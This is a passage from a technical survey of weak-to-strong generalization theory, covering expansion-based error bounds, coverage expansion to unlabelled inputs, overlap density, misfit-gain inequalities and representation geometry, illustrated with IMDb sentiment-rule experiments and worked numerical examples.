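| Supervisor's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Disagreement with pseudolabels, D | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound from Theorem 4.1, with ρ = 0 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Tighter bound, with ρ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Theorem 4.1 gives a bound of 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272), or about 0.09, for negative reviews and 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.746), or about 0.37, for positive reviews. Lang and colleagues report the tighter bound, which is 0.05 for the negative reviews and not visibly different for the positive ones. The bound is below α for the negative reviews, and the student improved on its supervisor there. The bound is above α for the positive reviews, and in the worst run the student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

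They conclude that the theory can distinguish cases where correction happens from cases where it doesn't. I would be cautious about this conclusion because it rests on only two cells, and because a bound above α doesn't predict failure.

 On average over the five runs, the student was right on 69.1% of the covered positive reviews, compared with the supervisor's 67.1%, so there was a small improvement, well within the spread between runs. On the negative reviews it averaged 95.5%, compared with 89.5%. (That average implies an error of 4.5%, slightly above the reported worst case of 0.04, so the two figures can't come from quite the same measurement.)

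With two labels, D and E together determine how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrected and how many new ones it made. Out of 100 covered negative reviews, the student corrected about 9.5 of the supervisor's 11 mistakes and made 2.5 new ones. Out of 100 covered positive reviews, it corrected about 13.5 of 33 and made 15.5 new ones. These figures are approximate because D and E are each the worst value over five runs and may come from different runs. Still, they suggest that the student didn't inherit over 40% of its errors on positive reviews, since the supervisor had labelled those reviews correctly.

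Lang and colleagues left out the inconsistency term when they computed the bounds in the table. For the negative reviews, the tighter bound stays below the supervisor's error as long as the student is robust on at least about 74% of the reviews. For the positive reviews, the second condition of Theorem 4.1 allows disagreement and inconsistency on a combined 29% of the reviews, and disagreement alone reaches that limit. Only the tighter version, which has a weaker condition, allows any inconsistency.

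### How they measured expansion

To estimate c, Lang and colleagues needed to know which mislabelled reviews have neighbours in a given set of correctly labelled ones. Few reviews in any dataset are paraphrases of each other, so the researchers generated neighbours. For each mislabelled review, a language model wrote a paraphrase that avoided both "incredible" and "horrible". GPT-4 then rewrote a randomly chosen sentence to include the word that gives the correct label. For example, "an incredible burden" becomes "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on true labels screened out paraphrases whose sentiment seemed to have changed.

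For a set U of good reviews, the estimate of c is the share of bad reviews whose generated neighbour is in U, divided by the share of good reviews that are in U. The theorem needs the smallest ratio over all relevant sets. Finding the minimum over all subsets is intractable in general, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it over just the relevant sets. Lang and colleagues therefore computed the ratio for the sets their five trained students produced and took the lowest.

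This search is heuristic and may miss a student of the same type whose set expands less, so it tends to overestimate c and make the bound look better than it is. Using only one generated neighbour per review has the opposite effect, since a bad review may have neighbours in U that the language model didn't write. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

They also prove that, with enough data, the measured expansion of any relevant set can't exceed its true expansion by much. The amount of data needed depends on the student's complexity. The SentenceBERT embeddings here have 768 dimensions, and the test set contains only one or two hundred mislabelled reviews per class, so the guarantee is far too loose to be useful at this scale.

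Lang and colleagues also adapted the self-training result to their own definitions. The adapted result requires expansion from bad inputs to good ones with c greater than α/(1 − α). This condition connects the theorem to the majority rule, because above the threshold the correctly labelled neighbours of any sufficiently large set of mislabelled inputs outweigh the set itself. The condition held for the negative reviews, where the measured value was 0.17 and the threshold was 0.12. It failed for the positive reviews, where the measured value was 0.32 and the threshold was 0.49. At least one student's errors therefore included a set of mislabelled positive reviews for which the generated paraphrases supplied too few correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh it. This is what locally dense errors would look like, and it happened in the class where the student improved least. However, a different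 choice of neighbours could change the result.

### From every neighbour to most neighbours

So far, a student has counted as robust at an input only if it gives the same answer to every neighbour. This is adversarial robustness, since one fluent paraphrase that changes the student's answer is enough to break it. Most reviews probably have such a paraphrase, in which case ρ would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Lang and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong generalization happens without adversarial training, so a theory that depends on this kind of robustness can't be the full explanation.

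They relax it by calling a student η-robust at x if its answer on x differs from its answers on at most a fraction η of x's neighbours. Suppose the student answers a random input and a random neighbour of that input differently with probability γ. By Markov's inequality, the student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of inputs. With γ = 0.02 and η = 0.2, that is at most 10%.

The data then have to satisfy a stronger condition, robust expansion. Ordinary expansion can depend on a few rare links between good and bad inputs, and a student that is consistent only on average might be inconsistent on those links. To rule this out, robust expansion weights each link between two neighbours by the product of their probabilities. A set U of good inputs expands robustly if every collection of inputs that accounts for at least 1 − η of the weight of U's links contains more than a fraction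 c · P(U | good) of the bad inputs. Under this condition, the theorem holds for students that are only η-robust.

The relaxation allows less inconsistency than it seems to when wrong labels are rare. If only a tenth of the weight of U's links leads to bad inputs, a student with η = 0.1 can be inconsistent on all of those links, and the robust expansion is zero. So η has to be below 0.1, and γ = 0.02 then allows more than 20% of inputs to fail the robustness test. On IMDb the limit on η is probably much lower, because the rules label only 6% of reviews and most paraphrases contain neither word. The adapted self-training result is less affected because it uses links from bad inputs to good ones, which are usually plentiful. The IMDb measurements cover only ordinary expansion, so they don't show whether robust expansion holds.

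### What the bound leaves open about location

Like other bounds on a total, Theorem 4.1 limits the error rate within a cell without locating the errors.

A coarse cell can hide large differences among its inputs. Suppose one contains 1,000 inputs, 200 of them mislabelled. Of the mislabelled inputs, 120 are in a pocket of 150 inputs about one subject, and the other 80 are scattered among the remaining 850. Inputs in the pocket are neighbours only of each other, and so are inputs outside it. The student gives each group its majority label, so it is wrong on the whole pocket and right everywhere else.

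| Cell | Inputs | Supervisor's errors | Student's errors | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 150 (15%) | 15% |
| Pocket | 150 | 120 (80%) | 150 (100%) | none |
| Rest | 850 | 80 (9.4%) | 0 | 0% |

In the coarse cell, the student disagrees with 110 pseudolabels, 30 in the pocket and 80 outside. It is right on 770 of the 800 good inputs, and the neighbours of those 770 include 80 of the 200 bad inputs. If no relevant set expands less than this one, c is about 0.42 and the tighter bound equals the student's true error of exactly 15%. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over the supervisor's 20% error. Within the pocket, however, the student is wrong on every input, while the supervisor is wrong on 80%. This failure becomes visible when the cell is split into the pocket and the rest. The bound then falls to zero outside the pocket, and there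 is no bound inside it because α is above one half.

The absence of a bound doesn't prove that the errors persist. A student that answered the whole pocket correctly would be just as consistent, though it would disagree with 120 labels there instead of 30. Training to match the pseudolabels favours the wrong answer, but a strong enough prior from pretraining, or stopping training early, could favour the right one. Predicting that errors persist where wrong labels dominate requires the majority rule, or some other account of which consistent student training selects.

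Lang and colleagues' results hold for any partition into cells with a constant true label, so the theorem doesn't determine how fine the cells should be. Cells that are too coarse hide pockets. If each cell holds a single input, α is either 0 or 1, and the input has no neighbours in its cell to correct its pseudolabel. An experimenter has to fix the cells, like the measure of similarity, before looking at the student's errors.

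## Coverage expansion to inputs the supervisor left unlabelled

Theorem 4.1 applies only to inputs that have a pseudolabel. The sentiment rules label 6% of the IMDb reviews, so a student trained on those labels must classify mostly reviews that the rules did not label.

Experimenters often correct an unrepresentative training set by reweighting it. If long reviews are half as common in training as in use, they can count each long review twice. Lang and colleagues point out that reweighting can't help when a supervisor abstains, because the labelled and unlabelled inputs don't overlap. The rules label a review if "incredible" and "horrible" occur in it unequally often and abstain otherwise, so the training set contains no reviews with equal counts that could be given more weight.

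Older guarantees don't help either. In a simplified version of this example, one published bound for learning from rules counts every unlabelled review as an error, so the bound is at least 94%. Wei and colleagues' self-training result requires the supervisor to be wrong on less than a third of each class. If abstentions count as mistakes, it applies only when the supervisor labels at least two thirds of the inputs.

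Accuracy on the unlabelled reviews depends on the student. The bag-of-words student learns only the rules' two words and classifies all the unlabelled reviews as negative, so it is right on 100% of the negative ones and 0% of the positive ones. A bag-of-words classifier has the capacity to do better, since one trained on true labels gets 84.9% of test reviews right. The student that uses SentenceBERT embeddings learns from the same pseudolabels and averages 85.8% on the unlabelled negative reviews and 74.9% on the positive ones.

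### Neighbours with right and wrong labels

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 bounds the student's error on the unlabelled inputs of a cell. It uses expansion and robustness as before, except that the sets that have to expand now consist of unlabelled inputs:

- Sets of unlabelled inputs that a student gets wrong satisfy (c, q)-expansion towards the correctly labelled inputs.
- Sets of unlabelled inputs that a student gets right satisfy (c, q)-expansion towards the mislabelled inputs.
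- The student fits the pseudolabels well enough that D + ρᵤ < c(1 − q − α).

Here α and D are still the supervisor's error rate and the student's disagreement rate on the labelled inputs, and ρᵤ is the share of unlabelled inputs at which the student isn't robust. The student's error on the unlabelled inputs, Eᵤ, then satisfies

Eᵤ ≤ [(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)] · ρᵤ + max(q, (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)))

Expansion limits the student's errors on unlabelled inputs because those errors imply disagreements with the supervisor on labelled ones. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 negative reviews and gets 100 of them wrong, the expansion constant c is 0.8, and the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with 120 of the labels. Let u be the share of unlabelled negative reviews that the student gets wrong. By expansion, more than a fraction 0.8u of the 900 correctly labelled reviews have a neighbour among those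 errors. Because the student is robust, it gets these labelled reviews wrong too, so it disagrees with the supervisor on at least 720u of them. It disagrees with only 120 labels in total, so u is at most 120/720, or 16.7%.

More than 0.8(1 − u) of the 100 mislabelled reviews have a neighbour among the unlabelled reviews that the student gets right, and the student answers these mislabelled reviews correctly too. That adds at least another 80(1 − u) disagreements. The total, 80 + 640u, still can't exceed 120, so u is at most 6.25%. The bound is tighter because when the student does well on the unlabelled reviews, most of its disagreements must be on the supervisor's mistakes, which leaves few for new errors.

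Co-training is the ideal case. In the earlier webpage example, we can treat pages as neighbours if they have the same words. If words and links are independent given the topic, any set of wordings is equally common among the unlabelled, correctly labelled and mislabelled pages on that topic. This gives c = 1 and q = 0, and the student is robust everywhere because it reads only the words. The bound is then the same as for labelled pages, so the 10% limit from that example also holds on pages whose links suggest no topic.

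### The measurements on unlabelled reviews

For IMDb, Lang and colleagues used a general form of the theorem with separate expansion values, c₁ towards correctly labelled reviews and c₂ towards mislabelled ones. Without the robustness term and q, this bound is (D − c₂α)/(c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α). The table also shows a looser bound, D/(c₁(1 − α)), which doesn't use the mislabelled neighbours and was calculated from Lang and colleagues' rounded measurements.

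| Unlabelled reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion towards correctly labelled reviews, c₁ | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion towards mislabelled reviews, c₂ | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound using both | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Bound using c₁ only | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The looser bound on the student's error is above 0.5 in both classes, so the guarantee depends on the mislabelled neighbours. The tighter bound is below 0.5 in both classes, which rules out a student that always answers "negative". A bound below 0.5 on negative reviews alone would not rule it out, because that student makes no errors on them.

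The bound for negative reviews, however, is sensitive to small changes in α because it divides one small difference by another. It would be about 0.48 if α were 0.10 instead of 0.11, and about 0.10 if α were 0.12. Lang and colleagues again left out the robustness term, which matters more here than it did for labelled reviews. With these measurements, the theorem covers the negative reviews only if the student is robust on about 98% of them, whereas about 79% is enough for the positive reviews.

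There has been little replication. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied the measurement for labelled inputs to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images, and obtained an error bound of 0.32, compared with an actual error of 0.17. It also reports coverage expansion.

### Which unlabelled inputs are at risk

Theorem 4.2 bounds only the total error, but its conditions suggest that the student is more likely to get an unlabelled input wrong if most of the input's labelled neighbours have wrong labels, or if it has few labelled neighbours.

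Suppose 15 negative reviews are all connected, either directly as neighbours or through a chain of neighbours. The supervisor has labelled five of them, four as "positive" and one as "negative". A student that gives neighbours the same answer must give all 15 the same answer. Training favours "positive" because it contradicts only one label, while "negative" contradicts four. The student therefore makes 15 errors, compared with the supervisor's four, and ten of the student's errors are on reviews the supervisor never labelled.

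Suppose ten unlabelled negative reviews are neighbours only of each other. A consistent student gives all ten the same answer, but neither answer contradicts any label, so the training objective doesn't favour either one. The answer depends on the student's prior tendencies, such as what it learned in pretraining or which class it defaults to. If these ten make up a tenth of the unlabelled reviews in their cell, a student that gets them all wrong violates expansion for any positive c unless q is at least 0.10, and the bound can't fall below q. A single labelled neighbour would make the objective favour one answer, though a fairly weak prior tendency could still outweigh it.

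An experimenter could tell these cases apart by retraining. Correcting the four wrong labels should change the student's answers in the group of 15 but not on the isolated ten. A student with different pretraining might answer the isolated ten differently, but it should still make the errors in the group of 15 if those inputs have the same neighbours and it fits the labels equally well. A student could make either group of errors without representing its supervisor.

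The IMDb measurements contain some evidence that errors spread in this way. Lang and colleagues wrote one unlabelled paraphrase for each labelled review, so c₁ is the student's error rate on paraphrases of correctly labelled reviews divided by its error rate on all unlabelled reviews. Similarly, c₂ compares its accuracy on paraphrases of mislabelled reviews with its accuracy on all unlabelled reviews. Multiplying by the student's average results gives rough error rates for each group:

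| Student's approximate error | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| All unlabelled reviews | 14% | 25% |
| Paraphrases of correctly labelled reviews | 2% | 19% |
| Paraphrases of mislabelled reviews | 16% | 59% |

In both classes, the student does much worse near the supervisor's mistakes. The real difference is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because c₁ and c₂ are the lowest values from five runs. The mislabelled reviews may also be harder to classify, since a positive review that contains "horrible" probably has mixed content. But the classifier that screened the paraphrases got all the remaining ones right, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain an error rate of 59%.

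In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied networks of linked items. They had a language model label a small subset of the items in each network, then trained a graph neural network, which combines information from linked items, to classify the rest. In DBLP, a network of publications, the language model labelled 64.7% of the "Database" items correctly on average, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of similar "Database" items to 21.6% in another. Unlabelled items in the worst cluster are therefore surrounded mostly by wrong labels.

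Their method, CANE, estimates how reliable the labels are in each cluster and requires more confidence before extending labels into an unreliable one. It beat the strongest competing method in eight of ten comparisons, with the largest gains on networks where the annotator's accuracy varied most between clusters. We would expect this if local label errors spread, although Thapaliya and colleagues found that the cluster estimates account for only part of the gain.

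CANE estimates reliability without true labels by checking how often an item's labelled neighbours share its label. This would fail where errors are dense, as in the group of 15. If the five labelled reviews there are all neighbours, each wrong label agrees with three of the other four labels and the one correct label agrees with none, so the wrong labels look more reliable.

Experimenters sometimes discard the supervisor's low-confidence labels, so that the supervisor in effect abstains on those inputs. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) applies Lang and colleagues' theory to this kind of filter. A stricter confidence threshold lowers the error rate of the remaining labels, but it also shrinks the labelled set and can make it less like the unlabelled inputs. Filtering therefore reduces the errors that spread from wrong labels but leaves more inputs with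 too few labelled neighbours.

That exchange is worthwhile if the student's prior tendencies are good. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a student that has already learned a difficult skill in pretraining, one that is useful across many tasks. The supervisor's imperfect labels add an easier, specialised skill, and the student ends up with both, even though it couldn't have learned the difficult one from those labels. But too much training on the labels can make the student forget the difficult skill, so the supervisor may still influence its answers on inputs with no labelled neighbours.

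### Overlap density

Shin, Cooper and Sala, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace the useful links between inputs to inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. For the sentiment rules, "horrible" is an easy pattern, and a remark like "I kept checking my watch" is a hard one. A review can contain either kind of pattern or both, and overlap density is the share of reviews that contain both.

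A review that calls a film horrible and also mentions checking a watch gets the label "negative" because of the word "horrible". From such correctly labelled reviews, the student can learn that the remark about the watch signals a bad review, and it can then classify reviews that contain only the remark. It can't learn this from easy-only reviews, which don't contain the hard pattern, or from hard-only reviews, whose labels are missing or unreliable. The student can therefore learn the hard pattern only from overlap reviews, which contain both patterns, however large the rest of the training set is.

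Their main theorem adapts Lang and colleagues' argument to a supervisor that does label hard-only inputs, but badly. Let ε₂ be its error rate on them, and let c measure expansion from correctly labelled overlap inputs to mislabelled hard-only ones. Then

error on hard-only inputs ≤ Dₕ + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − Dₒ − ρₒ)

where Dₕ is the student's disagreement with the supervisor on hard-only inputs, and Dₒ and ρₒ are its disagreement and lack of robustness on correctly labelled overlap inputs. With ε₂ = 0.4, c = 0.9, Dₕ = 0.4, Dₒ = 0.05 and ρₒ = 0, the student's error is at most about 12%, compared with the supervisor's 40%.

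A companion theorem covers hard-only inputs on which the supervisor abstains. If the student is robust and q is small, the student's error on these inputs is at most Dₒ/(c(1 − ε₁)), where ε₁ is the supervisor's error rate on overlap inputs and Dₒ now covers all the labelled overlap inputs. With c = 0.9 and Dₒ = ε₁ = 0.05, the bound is about 6%.

Neither formula contains the overlap density. Both describe the whole population of inputs, where even a rare kind of overlap input could expand well. Density matters because a real training set is finite and may contain too few overlap inputs for the student to learn the hard pattern. Evidence for its importance therefore has to come from experiments.

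Shin and colleagues ran the main experiment on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student. They had to estimate which inputs contained both patterns, since this isn't known in advance. They classed inputs as hard-only if the supervisor had low confidence on them, and classed any of the rest as overlap if its internal representation was close to that of some hard-only input. They then trained students on sets of a fixed size, varying the share of overlap inputs from 0% to 100%. Student accuracy generally rose with that share, from below the supervisor's level in some cases to near the strong ceiling in others. Results were similar on nine datasets where the supervisor combined simple rules.

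More accurate labels could also explain this result. Inputs are detected as overlap only if the supervisor was confident on them, so their labels are probably more accurate. In 15 of the 19 datasets, the inputs they replaced were mostly hard-only. Raising the share of overlap inputs therefore removed many of the worst labels, which should help the student even if it learns no hard pattern.

Their synthetic experiments separate the two explanations better. The researchers generated points with 20 easy and 20 hard features and hid the hard features from the supervisor, so it could only guess on hard-only points. Adding overlap points to the student's training set raised its accuracy, mainly on hard-only test points. Adding easy-only or hard-only points instead didn't improve accuracy on those test points. The supervisor labels easy-only points well, so accurate labels alone aren't enough.

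Another synthetic test mixed easy-only points in with the overlap points. Small amounts did little harm, but once easy-only points made up 30% or more of the training set, the student relied too heavily on the easy features and did worse. The bag-of-words student has a more severe form of the same problem. The easy pattern already predicts the label on an overlap input, so something has to make the student use the hard pattern as well.

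*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) examines how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does this. The supervisor is a linear network, which can do no better than chance on hard-only inputs, and the student is a two-layer nonlinear network. The paper's guarantees assume that inputs with both patterns outnumber hard-only inputs by a large enough factor. Given enough data, the student reaches almost zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the pseudolabels. In the experiments, training further until the student fitted every pseudolabel raised its test error back close to the supervisor's.

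When overlap is scarce, errors should remain mainly on hard-only inputs. The student falls back on its prior tendencies there if the supervisor abstained, and learns from labels barely better than noise if the supervisor guessed. In the synthetic experiments, students with very few overlap points also did worse than the supervisor on easy-only inputs, so extreme scarcity can cause errors on inputs that the supervisor labels correctly.

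Plentiful overlap can also teach the student a hard pattern backwards. Suppose 30 labelled reviews complain of "incredible boredom" and ten complain of "horrible boredom", and the rules label the 30 "positive" and the ten "negative". Unless the student's pretraining outweighs these labels, it may learn that boredom is a good sign and misjudge unlabelled reviews that complain of boredom without using "incredible" or "horrible".

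## Representation geometry and the supervisor errors a student can express

The student's internal features can also explain its mistake about boredom, without reference to neighbours. The student has a feature for complaints of boredom, and most of the labels that accompany it are wrong, so training gives the feature the wrong weight. A student without such a feature couldn't have learned this mistake.

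Theories of representation geometry treat the pretrained student as a fixed list of features and training as the choice of a weight for each one. The student learns an error in the pseudolabels if some combination of the features matches it; otherwise, the student can't repeat the error on new inputs, however closely it fits its training labels.

### Projection and misfit

Suppose a student scores two paraphrases of the same film review, and its features are identical for both, so it can only give them the same score. The correct score is 3 for each, but the supervisor gives the first a 6 and the second a 2. Under squared loss, the student fits these labels best by giving both paraphrases the average, 4.

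We can draw this in a plane, with the first paraphrase's score as the horizontal coordinate and the second's as the vertical one. The supervisor is at (6, 2), the truth is at (3, 3), and the student can only be on the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. Training projects the supervisor's point onto this line, which takes the student to the nearest point, (4, 4). The supervisor's error is (3, −1). The student inherits only the component along the line, (1, 1), because the projection removes the perpendicular component, (2, −2).

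The supervisor's mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the student's is 1, and the misfit between them is 4. The supervisor's error is the sum of the other two by Pythagoras' theorem, because the three points form a right-angled triangle.

The same holds with any number of inputs. Let f be the true function, g the supervisor's and s the student's. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of a(x)b(x) over all inputs, and ‖a‖² for the average of a(x)². Then

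‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

If s is the nearest function to g in a linear space, g − s is perpendicular to every function in that space. If the space also contains f, it contains s − f, so the last term is zero and

student error = supervisor error − misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general version in which the student's functions only have to form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of any two of them is also in the set. Starting from s, the student could then move a small fraction t of the way towards f without leaving the set. Since s is already as close to g as possible, this can't reduce the distance to g, so

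−2t⟨g − s, f − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖² ≥ 0

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≤ 0. The last term of the earlier expansion is therefore nonnegative, so the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

This result assumes nothing about the supervisor but three things about the student. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, which is true if the experimenter trains only a final linear layer on frozen features, but generally not if all the weights change. The set must also contain the true function, a condition called realizability. Finally, training must find the best fit over all inputs, not just a sample.

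A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions. It adds to the bound a term of order √A, where A is the lowest error that the student's features allow, and terms that shrink with the fourth root of the number of pseudolabels. These rates are slow, since halving the first term takes a fourfold reduction in A and halving the others takes sixteen times as many pseudolabels.

For a student that projects onto a linear space, Li and Cai replace the bound with an exact formula. The student's error is A, the error from being unable to express the whole truth, plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express. Its gain over the supervisor is the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out minus A, so it outperforms its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than A.

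### When the misfit measures improvement

Charikar and colleagues first tested their inequality on artificial data, where a random network generated the features that determine the correct answers. They pretrained a two-layer network as the supervisor and an eight-layer one as the student, then trained a final linear layer for each of 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, even when the student's features only approximated the true ones.

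When the two networks swapped roles, so that the eight-layer one supervised the two-layer one, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when both networks were pretrained on 5 tasks of 250 examples instead of 10 tasks of 2,000, because the larger network then learned poorer features than the smaller one. So a large misfit is a good sign only if there is another reason to believe the student's features can express the truth.

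They also predicted properties of real molecules, with a pretrained model called MolBERT as the student and much smaller transformers as supervisors. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, they trained a student on the labels of each of eight supervisors, then picked the one for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. This difference was 0.90 for the chosen student, whose actual error of 1.07 was the lowest of the eight. The difference therefore worked for ranking students, but it failed as an upper bound on their errors, which exceeded it by between 0.04 and 0.17 in all eight cases. The extra terms in the second theorem allow for this, and the most likely reason is that MolBERT's features can't express the truth exactly.

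### Classification and other losses

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, where models output probabilities and training usually minimises cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to this case. They show that the Pythagorean argument also works for Bregman divergences, a family of discrepancy measures that includes squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probability distributions. The student's cross-entropy on the true labels is then at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus the misfit, measured as a KL divergence.

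However, the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the theorem covers only a student that minimises it in the opposite order from ordinary training. If the supervisor gives "positive" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.31 in the theorem's order and 0.23 in the usual one.

Ordinary classifiers also violate the convexity assumption, because averaging the probabilities of two logistic classifiers doesn't generally produce another logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's features. With c classes, this adds an error term of order √(c/k). Most of their experiments used k = 100, which makes √(c/k) 0.14 for two classes but 3.2 for ImageNet's thousand classes, where the guarantee is nearly vacuous.

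With GPT-2 as the supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students, the larger students had larger misfits and lower test losses on all four language datasets. But the misfits were consistently larger than the gains, which contradicts the inequality if the student can express the truth and k is large. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that even students trained on correct labels had substantial test losses, so realizability failed. Gain and misfit agreed better when they measured gains against the strong ceiling's predictions instead of the true labels.

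Mulgund and Pabbaraju also note that a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The reviews that complain of boredom are an extreme example. All 40 are negative, but the rules label 30 of them 1, for positive, and only ten −1, for negative. A student that can't tell the 40 reviews apart gives each of them the average label, 0.5. The supervisor's mean squared error is 3, the misfit is 0.75 and the student's error is 2.25, as the Pythagorean identity requires. But the average has the same sign as the majority label, so the student classifies every review in this locally dense cluster as positive and gets all 40 wrong, while the rules get ten right.

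### What the supervisor can't learn and the student can

The misfit inequality takes the supervisor's error as given. Xue and colleagues instead derive that error from the supervisor's features, which lets them use the relation between the two models' representations to predict what the student inherits.

In their setup, both models keep their pretrained features fixed and learn only a linear function of them, with a penalty on large weights. The rest of the procedure is standard.

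They divide each model's features into two parts. The principal representation consists of the directions in which the training sample's variances and correlations with the labels are close to those of the whole population. The non-principal representation is the remainder. In the most interesting case, it consists of a huge number of directions, each with very little variance, which together identify each input like a serial number. A model can use these directions to memorise its training labels, but not to predict the labels of new inputs.

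The two models may have different numbers of features, so Xue and colleagues compare them through their kernels. A model's principal kernel, K, is a table of the inner products between the principal representations of every pair of the student's n training inputs. From it they define

P = (K/n)(K/n + (β + γ)I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, β is the penalty on large weights and γ is an additional penalty that arises from the non-principal features. P_w is this operator for the supervisor and P_s is the same operator for the student.

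Given a list of n labels, P returns the part of them that the model can express through its principal representation. P is approximately a projection, but it also shrinks patterns in the labels that the features express only weakly. A pattern with strength λ (an eigenvalue of K/n) keeps a fraction λ/(λ + β + γ) of its size. If β + γ = 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 keeps 91% and one with λ = 0.01 keeps 9%. P removes patterns that the principal features can't express at all.

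Their main result, Theorem 3.8, concerns the prediction gap between the student and the ceiling. With high probability, and with an error that vanishes as the samples grow,

prediction gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

where y is the list of correct labels for the student's training inputs and ‖·‖² is now a sum of squares. The operator I − P_w removes from the correct labels everything that the supervisor can express. What remains is the part it fails to learn, which is its error apart from the sign. P_s then removes whatever the student's principal features can't express, and the student inherits the rest.

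When the projections are exact and the supervisor can express everything that the student can, the gap is zero and the student matches the ceiling. This is also true when the two models have identical features, but the student then matches its supervisor too, so a gap of zero doesn't imply any improvement.

If instead the student can express everything the supervisor can, it copies the supervisor's predictions exactly, even if it can also express more. Mulgund and Pabbaraju reach the same conclusion from the misfit, which is zero whenever the student can express the supervisor's function. A richer representation is therefore not enough for weak-to-strong generalization in these models. The student must also lack the features that carry the supervisor's errors, or give them little weight.

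### An example with one noisy feature

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a problem in which the correct answer, y, is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has one informative feature, equal to y itself. The supervisor's informative feature mixes y with an unrelated random number ζ, which also has mean 0 and variance 1:

q = √η · y + √(1 − η) · ζ

Here η is the share of the feature's variance that comes from the correct answer. Both models also have a very large number of features that contain only noise.

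When η = 0.6, the best prediction the supervisor can make from its feature is √0.6 · q, or about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is therefore −0.4y + 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The student trains on labels of the form 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its informative feature is unrelated to ζ, so it learns to multiply the feature by 0.6 and predicts 0.6y on new inputs. Its error is −0.4y, with a mean square of 0.16.

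| Part of the supervisor's error | Mean square | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4y, answers too close to zero | 0.16 | Inherited |
| 0.49ζ, noise from the supervisor's feature | 0.24 | Filtered out |

The operator P_s keeps only patterns proportional to y, so it keeps the first part and removes the second. The student has a perfect feature but still understates every answer by 40%, because its labels understate the answers by 40% on average. More labels of this kind wouldn't help. The ceiling model, trained on correct labels, has almost no error, so the student closes 60% of the gap in squared error between the supervisor and the ceiling.

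Whether the inherited part matters depends on the task. If only the sign of the answer counted, the student would be right on almost every new input, since 0.6y has the same sign as y, while the supervisor would be wrong on about 22% of inputs.

### Memorising wrong labels without repeating them

The student in this example fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise, because its thousands or millions of meaningless features give it enough freedom to do so. Its misfit is close to zero on the training inputs and 0.24 on new inputs.

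This is benign overfitting, in which a model memorises wrong training labels without repeating the errors on new inputs. With enough meaningless features, each training input's combination of them is almost perpendicular to every other input's. The student can match a label by adding a correction along that input's own direction, which barely changes its predictions on other inputs. With 1,000 training inputs and 10 million meaningless features, for example, the corrections have a mean square of 0.24 on the training inputs. On a new input, each of the 1,000 corrections has a tiny random effect, and their combined effect has a mean square of about 0.24 × 1,000/10,000,000, or 0.000024.

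Xue and colleagues prove general conditions under which a student fits every pseudolabel and still beats its supervisor on new inputs. The student's non-principal features must be spread evenly enough to fit any set of labels, the penalty on large weights must be small, and the strong ceiling must be nearly perfect. The part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits must also be smaller than the whole error.

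Only errors uncorrelated with the student's principal features are harmless in this way. If an annotator labels all poodles as cats and the student has a principal feature for poodles, the student can fit the wrong labels by changing that feature's weight, and it will then mislabel new poodles too. Memorisation can also be harmful in models this theory does not cover, as in Oh, Song and Yun's experiments with a nonlinear student.

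Wu and Sahai study a more extreme case in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Their supervisor answers yes-or-no questions with an accuracy that approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student fits all of the supervisor's labels exactly, and its features include all of the supervisor's, so it could imitate the supervisor on new inputs. Even so, they prove in their main theorem that the student's accuracy approaches 100% if the supervisor labels enough inputs, and 50% if it labels too few.

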